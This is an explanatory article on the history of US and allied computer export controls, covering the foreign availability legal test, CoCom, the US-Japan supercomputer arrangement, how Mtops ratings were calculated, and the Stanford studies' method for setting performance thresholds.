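# Foreign availability and rising performance thresholds in computer export controls

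## What computer export controls were, and the legal test of foreign availability

Computer export controls required companies in the United States and allied countries to get their government's permission before shipping powerful computers to certain foreign buyers. The controls grew out of the Cold War. Governments eventually set the threshold as a level of computing performance, and raised it repeatedly as faster machines spread. One argument for raising it was that the buyers could get the same machines elsewhere. American law had a formal test for this, called foreign availability. People now make a looser form of the argument about AI chips and about whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training.

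An export license is a government's consent to send a particular item to a particular country or buyer. Most of the items at issue here are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now the main American statute, defines the term slightly more broadly, to include civilian items that also have uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), also treats sending software abroad and releasing source code to a foreign person inside the United States as exports.

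Officials keep a control list of items that need a license for export to at least some destinations. Controlling all computers would have covered every office machine, so officials set a control threshold, the performance level above which a computer export needs a license. From the early 1990s, performance was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

Other countries also made advanced equipment, and the United States coordinated its control list with its allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The allies set up CoCom in 1949 to keep strategically significant technology from the communist states. It grew to seventeen members, according to the Heritage Foundation: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and thirteen European countries. CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is a looser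 body through which member states exchange information about exports.

Computers were on the list because military and intelligence agencies used them. When the Carter administration refused to let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell a Cyber 76 to Moscow, Time reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency were using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret data from surveillance satellites, decipher intercepted codes and analyze tracking reports on Russian submarines. Equipment licensed for civilian use raised the same concern. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed five seismic systems to the Soviet Union for finding oil, and GAO, Congress's audit agency, later pointed out that the array processors inside the playback equipment could also be used for anti-submarine warfare.

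Nuclear weapons were the other main worry, but the case for control was more qualified. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, noted that the designers of the first atomic bombs worked with slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion on a fast computer requires data and codes that come partly from real tests, and few countries have them. But a country that has already tested can use computing power to replace some further tests, which can help it hide its progress.

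### The test, element by element

Such controls did little to hinder Moscow if a foreign firm would sell it an equivalent machine, and the American firm lost the sale. Congress addressed this problem in 1977 with a provision on goods "available without restriction from sources outside the United States." It then put the foreign availability test in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, where it remained, and later amendments made the test stricter and far more detailed.

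Section 5(f) of the Act, as amended and preserved in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, required the Secretary of Commerce to keep reviewing whether "controlled countries" could get licensed goods from outside the United States. If they could get enough goods of comparable quality to defeat the purpose of the license requirement, the Secretary "may not" go on requiring a license. The Secretary had no discretion, though the President could override the rule. The details are in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the Commerce Department that runs the licensing system. Part 768's list of controlled countries includes Russia, China, Cuba and North Korea, and still includes Estonia and Romania. The list has never covered every country that worried American officials,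 and it omits India and Pakistan.

The first element is a source outside the United States, meaning a supplier beyond American jurisdiction. Claimants can support this by showing that the foreign maker has no financial or administrative tie to a US company, or by listing the machine's components and their origins. The claim is therefore weaker for a computer built around American processors, even if its maker is foreign and assembles it abroad.

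The controlled country must also be able to get the item without effective restriction. The regulations call such an item "available-in-fact", whether the country makes it at home or can buy it from a third country. Under the statute, a third country counted if it did not restrict the export, or if the Secretary judged its restrictions ineffective. Membership in CoCom did not by itself show that a country's restrictions were effective, because having an item on its control list did not count as credible evidence that the country actually stopped the export. The rule is stricter for destinations that are not controlled countries, where goods that a buyer can get only under a cooperating ally's license ordinarily do not count as available.

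Sufficient quantity has the most demanding definition. For a controlled country, it is the amount that meets the country's military needs, so that additional American sales would not contribute significantly to its military potential. Comparable quality means that the foreign item has the characteristics specified in the control list and resembles the American one in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life. The Secretary could also consider cost, spare parts and scale of production.

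The last element, that the control is therefore ineffective, follows from the others but limits what they are used to show. A control on exports to a controlled country is ineffective when keeping it would not restrict that country's supply of militarily significant items. Lost American sales may lead a company to bring a claim, but they do not determine whether it succeeds.

Suppose a controlled country's armed forces need 60 computers of a certain class over the next three years. A firm in a neutral country with no export controls builds a machine that matches the American one in speed, reliability and service life, and will sell it to anyone. The firm makes 20 a year, but domestic customers have ordered 15 of them, which leaves 5 a year for export, or 15 over the three years. An American manufacturer files a foreign availability claim, supported by the rival's catalogue, a signed sales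 contract and a side-by-side technical comparison. The claim passes on source, availability-in-fact and quality, but fails on quantity because the control still keeps 45 of the 60 machines from the armed forces. If the rival opened a second production line and could export 20 a year, the same claim would succeed, even though neither computer had changed.

The figure of 60 is hard for the claimant to establish, because a company can photograph a competitor's product but rarely knows what a foreign military needs. Under Part 768, the Bureau seeks an analysis of those needs from the Defense and State Departments and other agencies, so the government may well supply the number that decides the case.

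### Claims, evidence and the President's override

Anyone may ask for a control to end by filing a claim, formally called a foreign availability submission. A company denied a license on national security grounds may instead file a narrower claim about that one sale within 90 days. If it wins, it gets approval only for the items, country and quantity in its application, and the Secretary must refuse if the approval would defeat the control. This prevents exporters from undoing a control through a series of small orders. Technical advisory committees, which advise Commerce on particular classes of goods, can certify availability to controlled countries, and the Secretary can open an assessment without a claim.

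On paper, the standard of proof favored the exporter. Under the statute, the Secretary had to accept an applicant's written representations if "reasonable evidence" supported them, unless "reliable evidence" contradicted them. Reasonable evidence is relevant and credible. Reliable evidence must also be dependable, such as a physical examination, a well-founded expert opinion or intelligence. Applicants can support their claims with catalogues, manuals, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness depositions. The Bureau's longer list of examples includes sales receipts, shipping documents, proof of serial production or spare factory capacity, and a sample of the foreign product. The Bureau also warns claimants that one such item is rarely enough for any of the criteria.

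Under the 1979 Act, the Secretary of Commerce decided whether foreign availability existed. Other departments saw the evidence and commented, but the Secretary did not need their agreement. For an outside claim, the Secretary had four months from the start of the assessment to decide and had to publish the result by the end of the fifth month. If Commerce missed the statutory deadline for publication, it lost the power to require a license for the goods. A positive finding about a controlled country then went to CoCom for up to four months of review, because the United States had agreed its control list with the other members.

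The President can keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability by determining that removing it would harm national security. This National Security Override requires negotiations with the supplier's government to shut off the alternative source. It lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. Once the override ends, after eighteen months at most, the Bureau may keep the control only to the extent that the foreign supply has stopped.

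The test has two large gaps in its coverage. It applies only to national security controls, so an item that passes can still need a license on foreign policy grounds. In 1996 President Clinton also removed encryption products from the mandatory test. One reason he gave in his order was that the government could not argue about their foreign availability in public or in court without exposing classified information.

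The procedure has produced at least one clear success for industry. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association of chip-equipment suppliers, claimed that China could already get plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into semiconductor wafers. Officials visited a Chinese producer and a Chinese factory that used a domestically made tool. The Under Secretary found that etchers of comparable quality were available to China in sufficient quantity from a Chinese source (Federal Register, 2015). Even then, the immediate result was only a proposal to other governments to take the item off the Wassenaar list.

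### What the 2018 Act kept

The Export Control Reform Act repealed most of the 1979 Act, including section 5(f). A transition clause in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code keeps regulations made under the old law in force until someone changes them, so Part 768 was still in force in June 2026, although it cited a repealed statute as its authority. On its program page, *Foreign Availability Assessments*, the Bureau of Industry and Security still invites exporters to file.

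Congress now requires much less. Commerce must "establish a process" for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make a control ineffective, along with "a mechanism to address that disparity." The mechanism could be decontrol, but the Act does not require that. A separate policy statement describes unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources as generally less effective. The old duty to stop requiring a license, the deadlines and the eighteen-month limit on the override remain only in a regulation, which Commerce can amend.

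The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* departs slightly from Part 768. Under the guidance, goods that a member of a multilateral control regime exports under license ordinarily do not count as available, whatever their destination, while Part 768 applies that exclusion only to non-controlled countries.

### Four claims that sound alike

People who say a computer is "available anyway" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

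Foreign availability is the legal finding just described. Worldwide availability is a looser claim, that so many sellers offer an item that nobody can keep it from a determined buyer. This claim counts American products too, so a computer made only in America and sold through dealers on five continents may be available worldwide but has no foreign availability. The looser claim can also become circular, since a government that lets its firms export freely creates the wide availability that then justifies letting them export more. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised a version of this worry in comments to GAO in 1998, saying that American transfers of computers and parts helped to create foreign availability.

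Official statements appear to conflict on whether a country's own ability to build an item counts as foreign availability. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) rejected indigenous capability as a definition because it "does not meet all the EAA criteria" (those of the 1979 Act), yet Part 768 counts home production, and the etching decision relied on it. These positions are consistent if home production satisfies only the requirement about where the item comes from. The country must still make enough machines of sufficient quality. China's etchers met that standard in 2015, while GAO judged in 1998 that the high-performance computers of China, India and Russia were too few and too weak.

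Controllability is how far a government can track and restrict an item's sales, transfers and uses at a cost that it and its industry will bear. Small, cheap machines that pass through many resellers are hard to control even if all of them come from California. A room-sized machine that one American firm installs and services is easy to control. It would remain so if a foreign rival began selling an equivalent machine to Moscow, but the control might then block every American sale without keeping Moscow from getting that capability.

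A government could raise a computer threshold on any of these grounds, or on none of them. Section 5(g) of the 1979 Act, the "indexing" provision, let Commerce provide for annual increases in performance levels as goods became obsolete. Commerce had to use the anticipated needs of the controlled countries' militaries as one criterion, but foreign availability was not a stated condition. The President had broader power. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on the decision to relax computer controls, explained that the President could remove or revise controls as American concerns and interests changed, and that no law required a foreign-availability analysis first.

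## From case-by-case licenses to a published supercomputer threshold, 1949 to 1994

For about thirty-five years after CoCom's founding, American officials decided computer exports to communist countries one sale at a time. Through the mid-1980s, nearly every sale needed explicit approval from the Commerce Department, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study of the controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). According to *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, Kuttner's critique of the system from about 1990, the Pentagon could then veto a sale to the Soviet bloc, and if CoCom embargoed the item, all the other members had to agree to an exception.

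License approval depended heavily on relations with the buyer's government. Under President Ford, Control Data sold several Cyber 17x computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and officials approved other systems for Soviet air traffic control and the Kama River Truck Plant. The Carter and Reagan administrations then tightened the rules in response to Soviet human rights policy and the invasion of Afghanistan, and cancelled several sales of large machines. Washington loosened its controls on sales to China. In 1985, while Washington was refusing all exceptions for the Soviet Union, requests to CoCom for exceptions for China peaked at 3,800, by Kuttner's account, and overwhelmed the small staff in Paris.

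Goodman and colleagues judged that the policy had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations" for the most powerful computers, because they knew of few cases in which a hostile country had covertly obtained and used one. Successful secret purchases would tend to be missing from the cases they knew about. However, a supercomputer of that period was hard to hide because it filled a room, cost tens of millions of dollars, and needed its manufacturer's engineers to keep it running.

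### Personal computers

Apple brought out the first commercially successful personal computer in 1977, and IBM followed in 1981. Within a few years, manufacturers in many countries were making them by the million. An individual license works when the seller knows the customer and delivers the machine directly. A dealer who sells a desktop computer over the counter doesn't know where it will go, and the buyer can carry it out of the country.

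The first general release came in January 1985. *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.* (Lachica, 1985) reported that a computer needed no license if it processed fewer than two million bits a second and had no more than 1.15 million bits of memory, about 144 kilobytes. Commerce named the Apple II and Radio Shack's TRS 80 among the qualifying models, and Goodman and colleagues add the IBM PC-XT. The change was smaller than some American producers had expected. A member of one of Commerce's technical advisory committees warned that the rules also restricted a user's ability to reprogram a machine, so much would depend on how licensing officers read them.

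CoCom's members had agreed to the change the previous summer because such products were already widely made and sold around the world. Since the allies were revising their common list by agreement, nobody had to show that Moscow could get enough comparable computers from foreign makers.

The next large release, in 1989, did go through the foreign availability procedure, which had a poor record. GAO found in February 1988 that Commerce took an average of 16 months to complete a case, compared with the 90 days envisioned in the 1979 Act, and that some unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months. Officials had trouble getting evidence and were reluctant to publish a determination unless the Defense Department agreed.

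On July 18, 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced, over Defense's objections, a positive finding of foreign availability for computers comparable to IBM's PC/AT. Most of these used Intel's 80286 processor or an equivalent (COMPUTE!, *PC Glasnost*, 1989). *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* (Goodwin, 1989) reported that Commerce's survey of suppliers had found such machines in 11 countries and from 70 vendors outside CoCom, and that Mosbacher pointed to computers from Taiwan, India, Brazil and China that the Soviet bloc already had. A Commerce official told the press that the department also had evidence of assembly in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

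Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called in reporters the next day. He said the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess" and that he would have preferred to release less sophisticated machines (Los Angeles Times, *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets*, 1989). The Pentagon had argued against the change throughout an 18-month review. A formal policy change would have needed its approval, but a finding by the Secretary of Commerce did not, and Mosbacher issued one without telling Cheney or the President in advance. The White House then backed Mosbacher.

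The two men's underlying disagreement was about quantity. If the Soviet armed forces could already buy all the AT-class computers they needed, American sales would add nothing to their capabilities. The count of seventy vendors is good evidence that a buyer could find a seller, but it is weaker evidence of how many machines those sellers could deliver, and it does not show how many of the processors inside came from American companies. Current and former Pentagon officials argued that large numbers of these computers, joined in networks, would improve Soviet research, logistics and communications. But press accounts of the dispute give no estimate from either department of how many computers the Soviet military had or needed. One former official gave a concrete example of military use, saying that American forces planned the targeting of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe on the Apple II.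 The example was poorly suited to an argument against the new rule, because Commerce had already freed the Apple II from control in 1985.

Mosbacher had a practical argument that did not depend on the number of vendors. By 1989 the United States was the only CoCom member still objecting to AT-class sales to the bloc, the Los Angeles Times reported. A British engineering firm, Simon-Carves, had already signed a $450 million contract for a factory in Soviet Armenia that might produce 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. When American officials asked for a CoCom review, the British government refused, saying the technology was too innocuous to need one. An ally that read the rules loosely damaged the control as much as suppliers in Taiwan did.

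CoCom accepted the American recommendation, and the release took effect on August 15, 1989. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* reported that day that the final order went beyond the July announcement, adding laptops and more powerful models in IBM's PS/2 line at the allies' urging. Commerce had left laptops out of its availability study at the Pentagon's insistence, COMPUTE! reported, so their release rested on diplomacy rather than on the study's evidence. According to Time, the newly freed machines were ten times as powerful as those that companies could already ship freely. Models with Intel's faster 80386 processor remained under control.

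In 1990 the White House proposed that CoCom lift controls on all computers with a processing data rate, CoCom's measure at the time, of up to 275 megabits a second. The limit in 1985 had been two megabits. The change would cover most off-the-shelf personal computers, and the allies agreed to it in June. The White House statement described 275 as halfway to the "China Green Line," the 550 megabits up to which CoCom already treated sales to China leniently, so the new limit partly reflected an earlier diplomatic compromise as well as the state of the market. A year later the members halved their list of controlled civilian technologies, and Tech Monitor reported that Western firms could now sell the Soviets a Control Data Cyber 960 without a license.

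Commerce relied on foreign availability again in the early 1990s, this time for ordinary business machines. The director of its Office of Foreign Availability announced that the license threshold would rise from 12.5 to 67 Mtops. Tech Monitor noted that the change had to wait for the allies' review for destinations under CoCom controls.

### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

The problem was simpler for large scientific computers because so few companies made them. In the early 1980s Japanese manufacturers began to compete seriously with Cray and Control Data. From then on, the United States could keep a machine from a buyer only if Japan also refused the sale. If Japan allowed it, the American exporter could also cite foreign availability to argue for ending the control. American officials therefore opened talks with Japan, and in 1984 the two governments, whose countries supplied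 almost all high-performance computers, agreed to regulate exports of them jointly.

For the first seven years the arrangement covered a list of specific machines, the ten or so fastest. A new model came under it if it exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations a second. (Floating-point arithmetic can handle very large and very small numbers, and most scientific simulation depends on it.) Exporters could still send a listed computer abroad, but with safeguards against misuse. They might have to arrange round-the-clock surveillance, limit who could enter the site, or install software that recorded what jobs the machine ran. The supercomputer threshold, at which these extra conditions began, was higher than the ordinary license threshold.

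Neither government published the terms, and Kuttner wrote that the existence of the agreement was classified. Commerce worked out the definition and the safeguards informally with each manufacturer, sale by sale. Companies came to see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected Japanese firms had an easier time. According to Kuttner, whose sources included Intel's director of import and export affairs and officials of American trade associations, Japanese salesmen told customers they would face less red tape if they bought Japanese. The complaint is plausible, but it comes from the companies that stood to gain from looser rules.

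Congress required a public definition of a supercomputer in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. That December, Commerce proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, which was introduced in 1976. Industry thought this was too low. In January 1990, Commerce proposed three levels, 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, with stricter safeguards for riskier destinations. As Kuttner described the plan, sales below 150 Mflops would be relatively free, while the usual safeguards would start above 150 Mflops for countries outside CoCom and at 300 Mflops for CoCom members.

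Commerce could not finish the rule until it had settled matters with Tokyo, and by late 1990 the arrangement was in trouble because several European firms that it did not bind seemed ready to enter the market. Components were another gap. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian specialists, examined the transputer, a British microprocessor that engineers could join in large numbers without special equipment. Tens or hundreds of the chips fitted in a suitcase, and a few hundred together had a theoretical peak of several hundred Mflops. An Indian center had begun to produce a computer based on them. The paper added, however, that for the largest systems the hard part was the software. Intel had spent hundreds of man-years on programs to manage its parallel computers, and the hardware was "all but useless" without them, so a country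 that could buy the parts of a supercomputer was still some way from having a working one.

The United States and Japan renegotiated their supercomputer controls between March and June 1991. They dropped the list of named machines and applied safeguards to any computer of 195 Mtops or more. Each government got 30 days to review the other's license applications. The safeguards now had five levels, depending on the destination. None applied to exports between the two countries, and very few applied to exports to close allies such as Britain and France. Exports to a group that included South Korea and Sweden required a safeguards plan, and exports to a riskier group also required a certificate from the importing government. Officials would ordinarily refuse licenses for countries such as Iran.

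Exporters seemed pleased at first, and at least one machine, the Cray XMS, was freed from controls. But because Mtops and Mflops are roughly equivalent for scientific computers, the new threshold was only a little above the speed of the Cray-1, by then fifteen years old.

### How officials rated a computer in Mtops

CoCom had adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) in June 1990 because each of the older units covered only part of the market. Mflops counted only floating-point arithmetic, and the processing data rate was a poor guide to supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. CTP put desktops and supercomputers on a single scale. Commerce published the formula in 1992 and revised it in February 1994 in *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, which then ran the licensing system.

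The calculation starts with a single computing element, typically one arithmetic unit. Its effective calculating rate, R, is the number of operations it can complete in a microsecond, which is the same as millions of operations a second. If t is the time in microseconds for one operation, then:

- for floating-point arithmetic, R = 1/t, using whichever is faster of addition and multiplication;
- for integer arithmetic, R = 1/(3t), using addition, so that an integer addition earns a third of the credit.

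The next factor, L, adjusts for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the element handles. Longer words carry more precision and earn more credit:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The element's theoretical performance, TP, is R × L. If the element does both kinds of arithmetic, its TP is the higher of the two results. The CTP of a computer with only one element is that element's TP.

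A hypothetical workstation has one processor that completes one operation at a time. It takes 0.02 microseconds to do either a 64-bit floating-point addition or a 32-bit integer addition. For floating-point work, R is 1/0.02, or 50, and L is 1, so TP is 50. For integer work, R is 1/(3 × 0.02), or about 16.7, and L is 2/3, so TP is about 11. The workstation's rating is the higher figure, 50 Mtops.

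A machine with several elements gets less than the sum of its parts, because processors lose time exchanging data:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ

The elements run from fastest to slowest, and each coefficient C stands for how well that element connects to the others. Where they do not share memory, C is 0.75 for the second to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slow connections reduce it further. Officials multiplied C by S/20, where S is the capacity of the element's data channels in megabytes a second, unless S was 20 or more. (The second to twelfth elements escaped this reduction if each rated above 50 Mtops. Processors that shared memory had a separate coefficient.)

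Five of the hypothetical processors with fast channels would rate 50 + 4 × 0.75 × 50, or 200 Mtops, just over the 1991 supercomputer threshold. With channels of only 5 megabytes a second, they would rate 87.5 Mtops, well below it.

The calculation used only the hardware's theoretical capabilities, so nobody had to run a program on it. If a manufacturer's brochure claimed that the processors worked simultaneously, officials assumed that they did. The formula also gave no combined rating to separate computers on an ordinary office network. This exclusion was reasonable in 1994, but it later became one of the reasons for abandoning Mtops.

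### Proposals for a threshold that would move

A fixed performance threshold went out of date almost at once, and two committees of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had proposed a remedy before the 1991 negotiations ended. The earlier committee produced the 1988 study *Global Trends in Computer Technology and Their Impact on Export Control* at the State Department's request. *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports* (Reppert, 1988), an Associated Press report, summarized its findings. The committee found that ever more powerful computers were becoming commodities that were cheap, small, plentiful and interchangeable. These qualities kept the industry healthy but also made the products "effectively uncontrollable." The committee wanted the government to publish a list of such goods and exempt them from controls, at least in trade among CoCom members.

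The committee still wanted some controls. It estimated that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in many computer technologies, far enough that stolen Western production technology would help the Soviets "tremendously." So it urged officials to concentrate on supercomputers and chip fabrication lines. It also wanted to bring South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong into the CoCom system before they became major suppliers to the bloc.

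The later committee, a subpanel on computers, reaffirmed the 1988 findings and turned them into a test. In the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), a computer product becomes a commodity when it meets six of eight conditions:

- cumulative world production of at least a million units
- a price under $25,000
- makers in at least two countries outside CoCom
- sale through several kinds of outlet, or in bulk
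- other products that can do the same job
- a volume under one cubic meter
- no special qualifications needed to buy it
- no need for the manufacturer's own service

A personal computer with an 80286 chip passed the test easily. Supercomputers went into a "high-walls" class, for products that a government can track individually because they are few and depend on the vendor. Only one of the test's eight conditions concerned foreign supply, and a product could fail that condition and still pass. The test measured controllability, which the subpanel preferred because it had a low opinion of foreign availability assessments. It found that terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no satisfactory working definition, so each agency interpreted them to suit its own concerns.

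The subpanel proposed indexing the supercomputer threshold so that it rose with the technology. Agencies were still applying the 100 Mflops level, and experts expected desktop computers to pass it during 1991. The number of sites to police would then grow from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could manage. The subpanel asked officials to consider the 1988 study's idea of controlling only some fixed percentage of the most powerful machines, as measured by standard benchmark tests. It also proposed that, unless an agency objected, controls on most products should expire after ten years for a machine costing $1 million or more and after two years for one costing $4,000 or less.

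Intel proposed a simpler version, in which a supercomputer outside CoCom would be any machine with more than 25 percent of the speed of the fastest one in commercial service. Kuttner calculated this threshold at about 500 Mflops for 1990 and reported that manufacturers expected to exceed 10,000 Mflops by 1993. On that forecast, Intel's rule would have set the 1993 threshold at 2,500 Mflops or more. The actual threshold that year was 195 Mtops. Intel had an interest in the matter because it made both parallel supercomputers and a 60-Mflops chip sold by mass-market retailers.

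Indexing the threshold to the market lets officials focus enforcement on the machines they can realistically watch, and avoids a political fight over each increase. Its weakness as a security measure is that a computer that can help design a missile remains just as useful for that purpose after a faster one comes on the market. Indexing preserves a gap between the best American machines and those a hostile buyer can get, but the buyer's own capability keeps rising. The indexing provision of the 1979 Act had allowed for this by requiring Commerce to consider what foreign militaries were likely to need. The subpanel's answer was to keep supercomputers under control, with stricter levels for the countries of greatest concern, and to permit some sales to those countries only for specific uses and under supervision.

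The technical forecast held up well. Goodman (1997) noted in *The Global Diffusion of Computing* that manufacturers were making millions of microprocessors a year with between half and four times the performance of a 195-Mtops "supercomputer." But the case for uncontrollability came from a small group. Seymour Goodman chaired both Academies committees, seven people sat on both, and Goodman later led the 1995 Stanford study, so the agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate inquiries would have been.

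### The 1994 increase and the end of CoCom

The fixed threshold affected workstation makers first. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in California in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the supercomputer threshold because the company's workstations now exceeded it. That September, an interdepartmental committee on trade promotion recommended raising the threshold from 195 to 2,000 Mtops as part of a plan to increase American exports.

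The United States still needed Japan's agreement. The 1984 arrangement had kept a second supplier from undercutting American controls, but Washington could not loosen those controls on its own without breaking it. Talks began in October and ended in December with a threshold of 1,500 Mtops. For the hypothetical processor above, this raised the threshold from 5 processors to 42.

Commerce put the new level into effect on February 24, 1994. The Bureau of Export Administration attributed the change to the agreement with its "partner in the supercomputer regime" and said it was still seeking a level of 2,000 Mtops. It cited no foreign availability finding and no analysis of what a 1,500-Mtops computer would let a foreign military do. Because the rule concerned foreign affairs, the Bureau did not have to seek public comment first.

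The same rule set several thresholds below the one for supercomputers. Most buyers could receive a computer of up to 260 Mtops without an individual license. Above that level, the national security license requirement applied to controlled destinations. Many other countries could get up to 1,000 Mtops on a standing authorization, or 500 if they were on a list of nuclear proliferation concerns. A 600-Mtops machine might therefore ship to one country without an individual license but need one for another.

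The 260 level followed one of CoCom's last changes to its own list. The members dissolved the organization on March 31, 1994, as Commerce recorded in the Federal Register that May. CoCom had worked by unanimity, which gave the United States a veto over what its allies agreed to release. Its successor did not begin until 1996. The supercomputer arrangement with Japan was a separate agreement and continued after CoCom ended. In early 1995, American officials were already reviewing the 1,500-Mtops threshold ahead of another round of talks with Japan.

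## A method for choosing the threshold: the Stanford studies of 1995 and 1998

An interagency group led by the National Security Council requested a study for the 1995 review of the 1,500-Mtops threshold. Commerce and Defense officials sponsored the study, Commerce paid for it, and Goodman and colleagues at Stanford carried it out.

The Stanford studies proposed replacing bargaining between agencies and industry with a calculation that anyone could repeat when new data came in. Officials would first check whether a computer threshold could do any good, then find the range of performance in which it could, and finally pick a number.

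### Three premises

A threshold makes sense, on this account, only if three things are true:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need a high-performance computer. Without one, a country cannot solve them, or can solve them only in a badly degraded form.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that let governments control them effectively.

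The control has no purpose if no important problem requires such a machine, or if no country of concern could use the results. For example, a supercomputer that can design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that cannot build the aircraft. If governments cannot control the machines, the policy will not work, though its purpose may be good.

Goodman and colleagues also stated two assumptions behind these premises. The first is that speed is the most important property of a computer for these problems, and that a single rating such as CTP measures it well enough. The second is that countries of concern have no supplier outside the control system. Foreign availability would violate this second assumption, and the method treats it as only one of several ways control can fail.

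They thought all three premises had clearly held during the Cold War and still held in 1995, though less strongly. They did little to test whether countries of concern could use the machines, which they regarded as a job for foreign policy officials and the intelligence agencies. GAO later criticized this omission, along with the lack of evidence that the machines were uncontrollable.

### The lower and upper bounds

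The lower bound is the level below which a control is futile. A country of concern can get computing power in two ways that export licensing does not stop. It can buy a Western machine that is too common to control, or it can use the best machine it already has. (The second category leaves out single installations that Western governments supervise under a safeguards plan.) If U is the performance of the most powerful uncontrollable machine and F is the performance of the most powerful machine that countries of concern already have, then:

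lower bound = the greater of U and F

Until the early 1990s, F could be the larger number. Russia, China and India could not make fast processors, so their engineers joined many slower ones together, and some of the resulting computers outperformed the Western machines that anyone could buy. India's program grew partly out of the controls. Its weather bureau had received a Cray in 1986, under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, which had a peak speed of 1,500 Mflops with 64 imported microprocessors. But by then Western workstation makers were also joining processors together, and within three years their machines had overtaken most, if not all, of the foreign ones.

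So in 1995 U set the lower bound, and the machines behind it were American. The number therefore measured controllability, not foreign availability.

The upper bound comes from the uses of computers. Each important application has a minimum requirement, the least performance with which someone can do it usefully. Applications that need less than the lower bound are already lost to control. The upper bound is the smallest requirement among the rest:

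upper bound = the lowest minimum requirement that is still above the lower bound

A threshold above this level would release the computers needed for at least one application that the government could still have protected.

Both bounds change over time. The minimum requirement for a given problem falls because better algorithms, models and system software get the same result with less computing. It does not rise, since a computer that has solved a problem once can solve it again. The performance of computers whose export cannot be controlled rises every year.

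Suppose an application needs 9,000 Mtops today and uncontrollable machines reach 4,000. Better software cuts the application's requirement by 10 percent a year, while the machines improve by 40 percent a year. After one year the application needs 8,100 Mtops and the machines reach 5,600. After two years it needs 7,290 and they reach 7,840, so controls can no longer keep the necessary hardware from a determined buyer. The upper bound then rises to the requirement of the next most demanding application. If the software had not improved, the crossing would have come a year later.

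Engineers always seem to need a bigger computer because they use each new machine to attempt a larger problem, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid. Goodman and colleagues treated the larger problem as a separate application with its own computing requirement.

### What makes a computer uncontrollable

There is no sharp line between controllable and uncontrollable machines. Goodman and colleagues described a scale, and where a machine stops being controllable depends on how much cost and effort people will tolerate, which officials, manufacturers and users judge differently. Six features push a computer toward the uncontrollable end:

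- **Size.** A small computer is easy to move and runs in an ordinary room. A large one may need liquid cooling and its own power supply.
- **Units sold.** A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ran from about 200 units to several thousand.
- **Price of the smallest version.** Below about half a million dollars, many university and corporate departments can buy a machine out of their own budgets. The market is larger still at $100,000 to $200,000.
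- **Sales channels.** A manufacturer may lose track of machines that it sells in bulk to dealers.
- **Ease of upgrade.** If users can add processors themselves, a small machine that needed no license can become a large one without the manufacturer's knowledge.
- **Age on the market.** Owners replace and resell old machines, and the manufacturer's records go out of date. One company reckoned that customers removed half of its systems within four years.

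Upgrades were the newest of these problems. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. On most machines of this type, the owner could turn the small version into the large one by switching the computer off and inserting more processor boards. Cray's CS6400, which held up to 64 processors, could be upgraded without being switched off. Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident they still knew where nearly all their cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors were inside. Goodman and colleagues considered the CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series to be the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995.

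Projecting the lower bound forward required an estimate of when a new product would become uncontrollable. As a rule of thumb, the 1995 study put this at about two years after the first shipment, near the end of the product's cycle, when enough units are in use to feed a second-hand market. The near-term projections were fairly solid because the machines that would count as uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995, so their performance was known. Projections for the end of the decade were less certain because they depended on products that did not exist yet.

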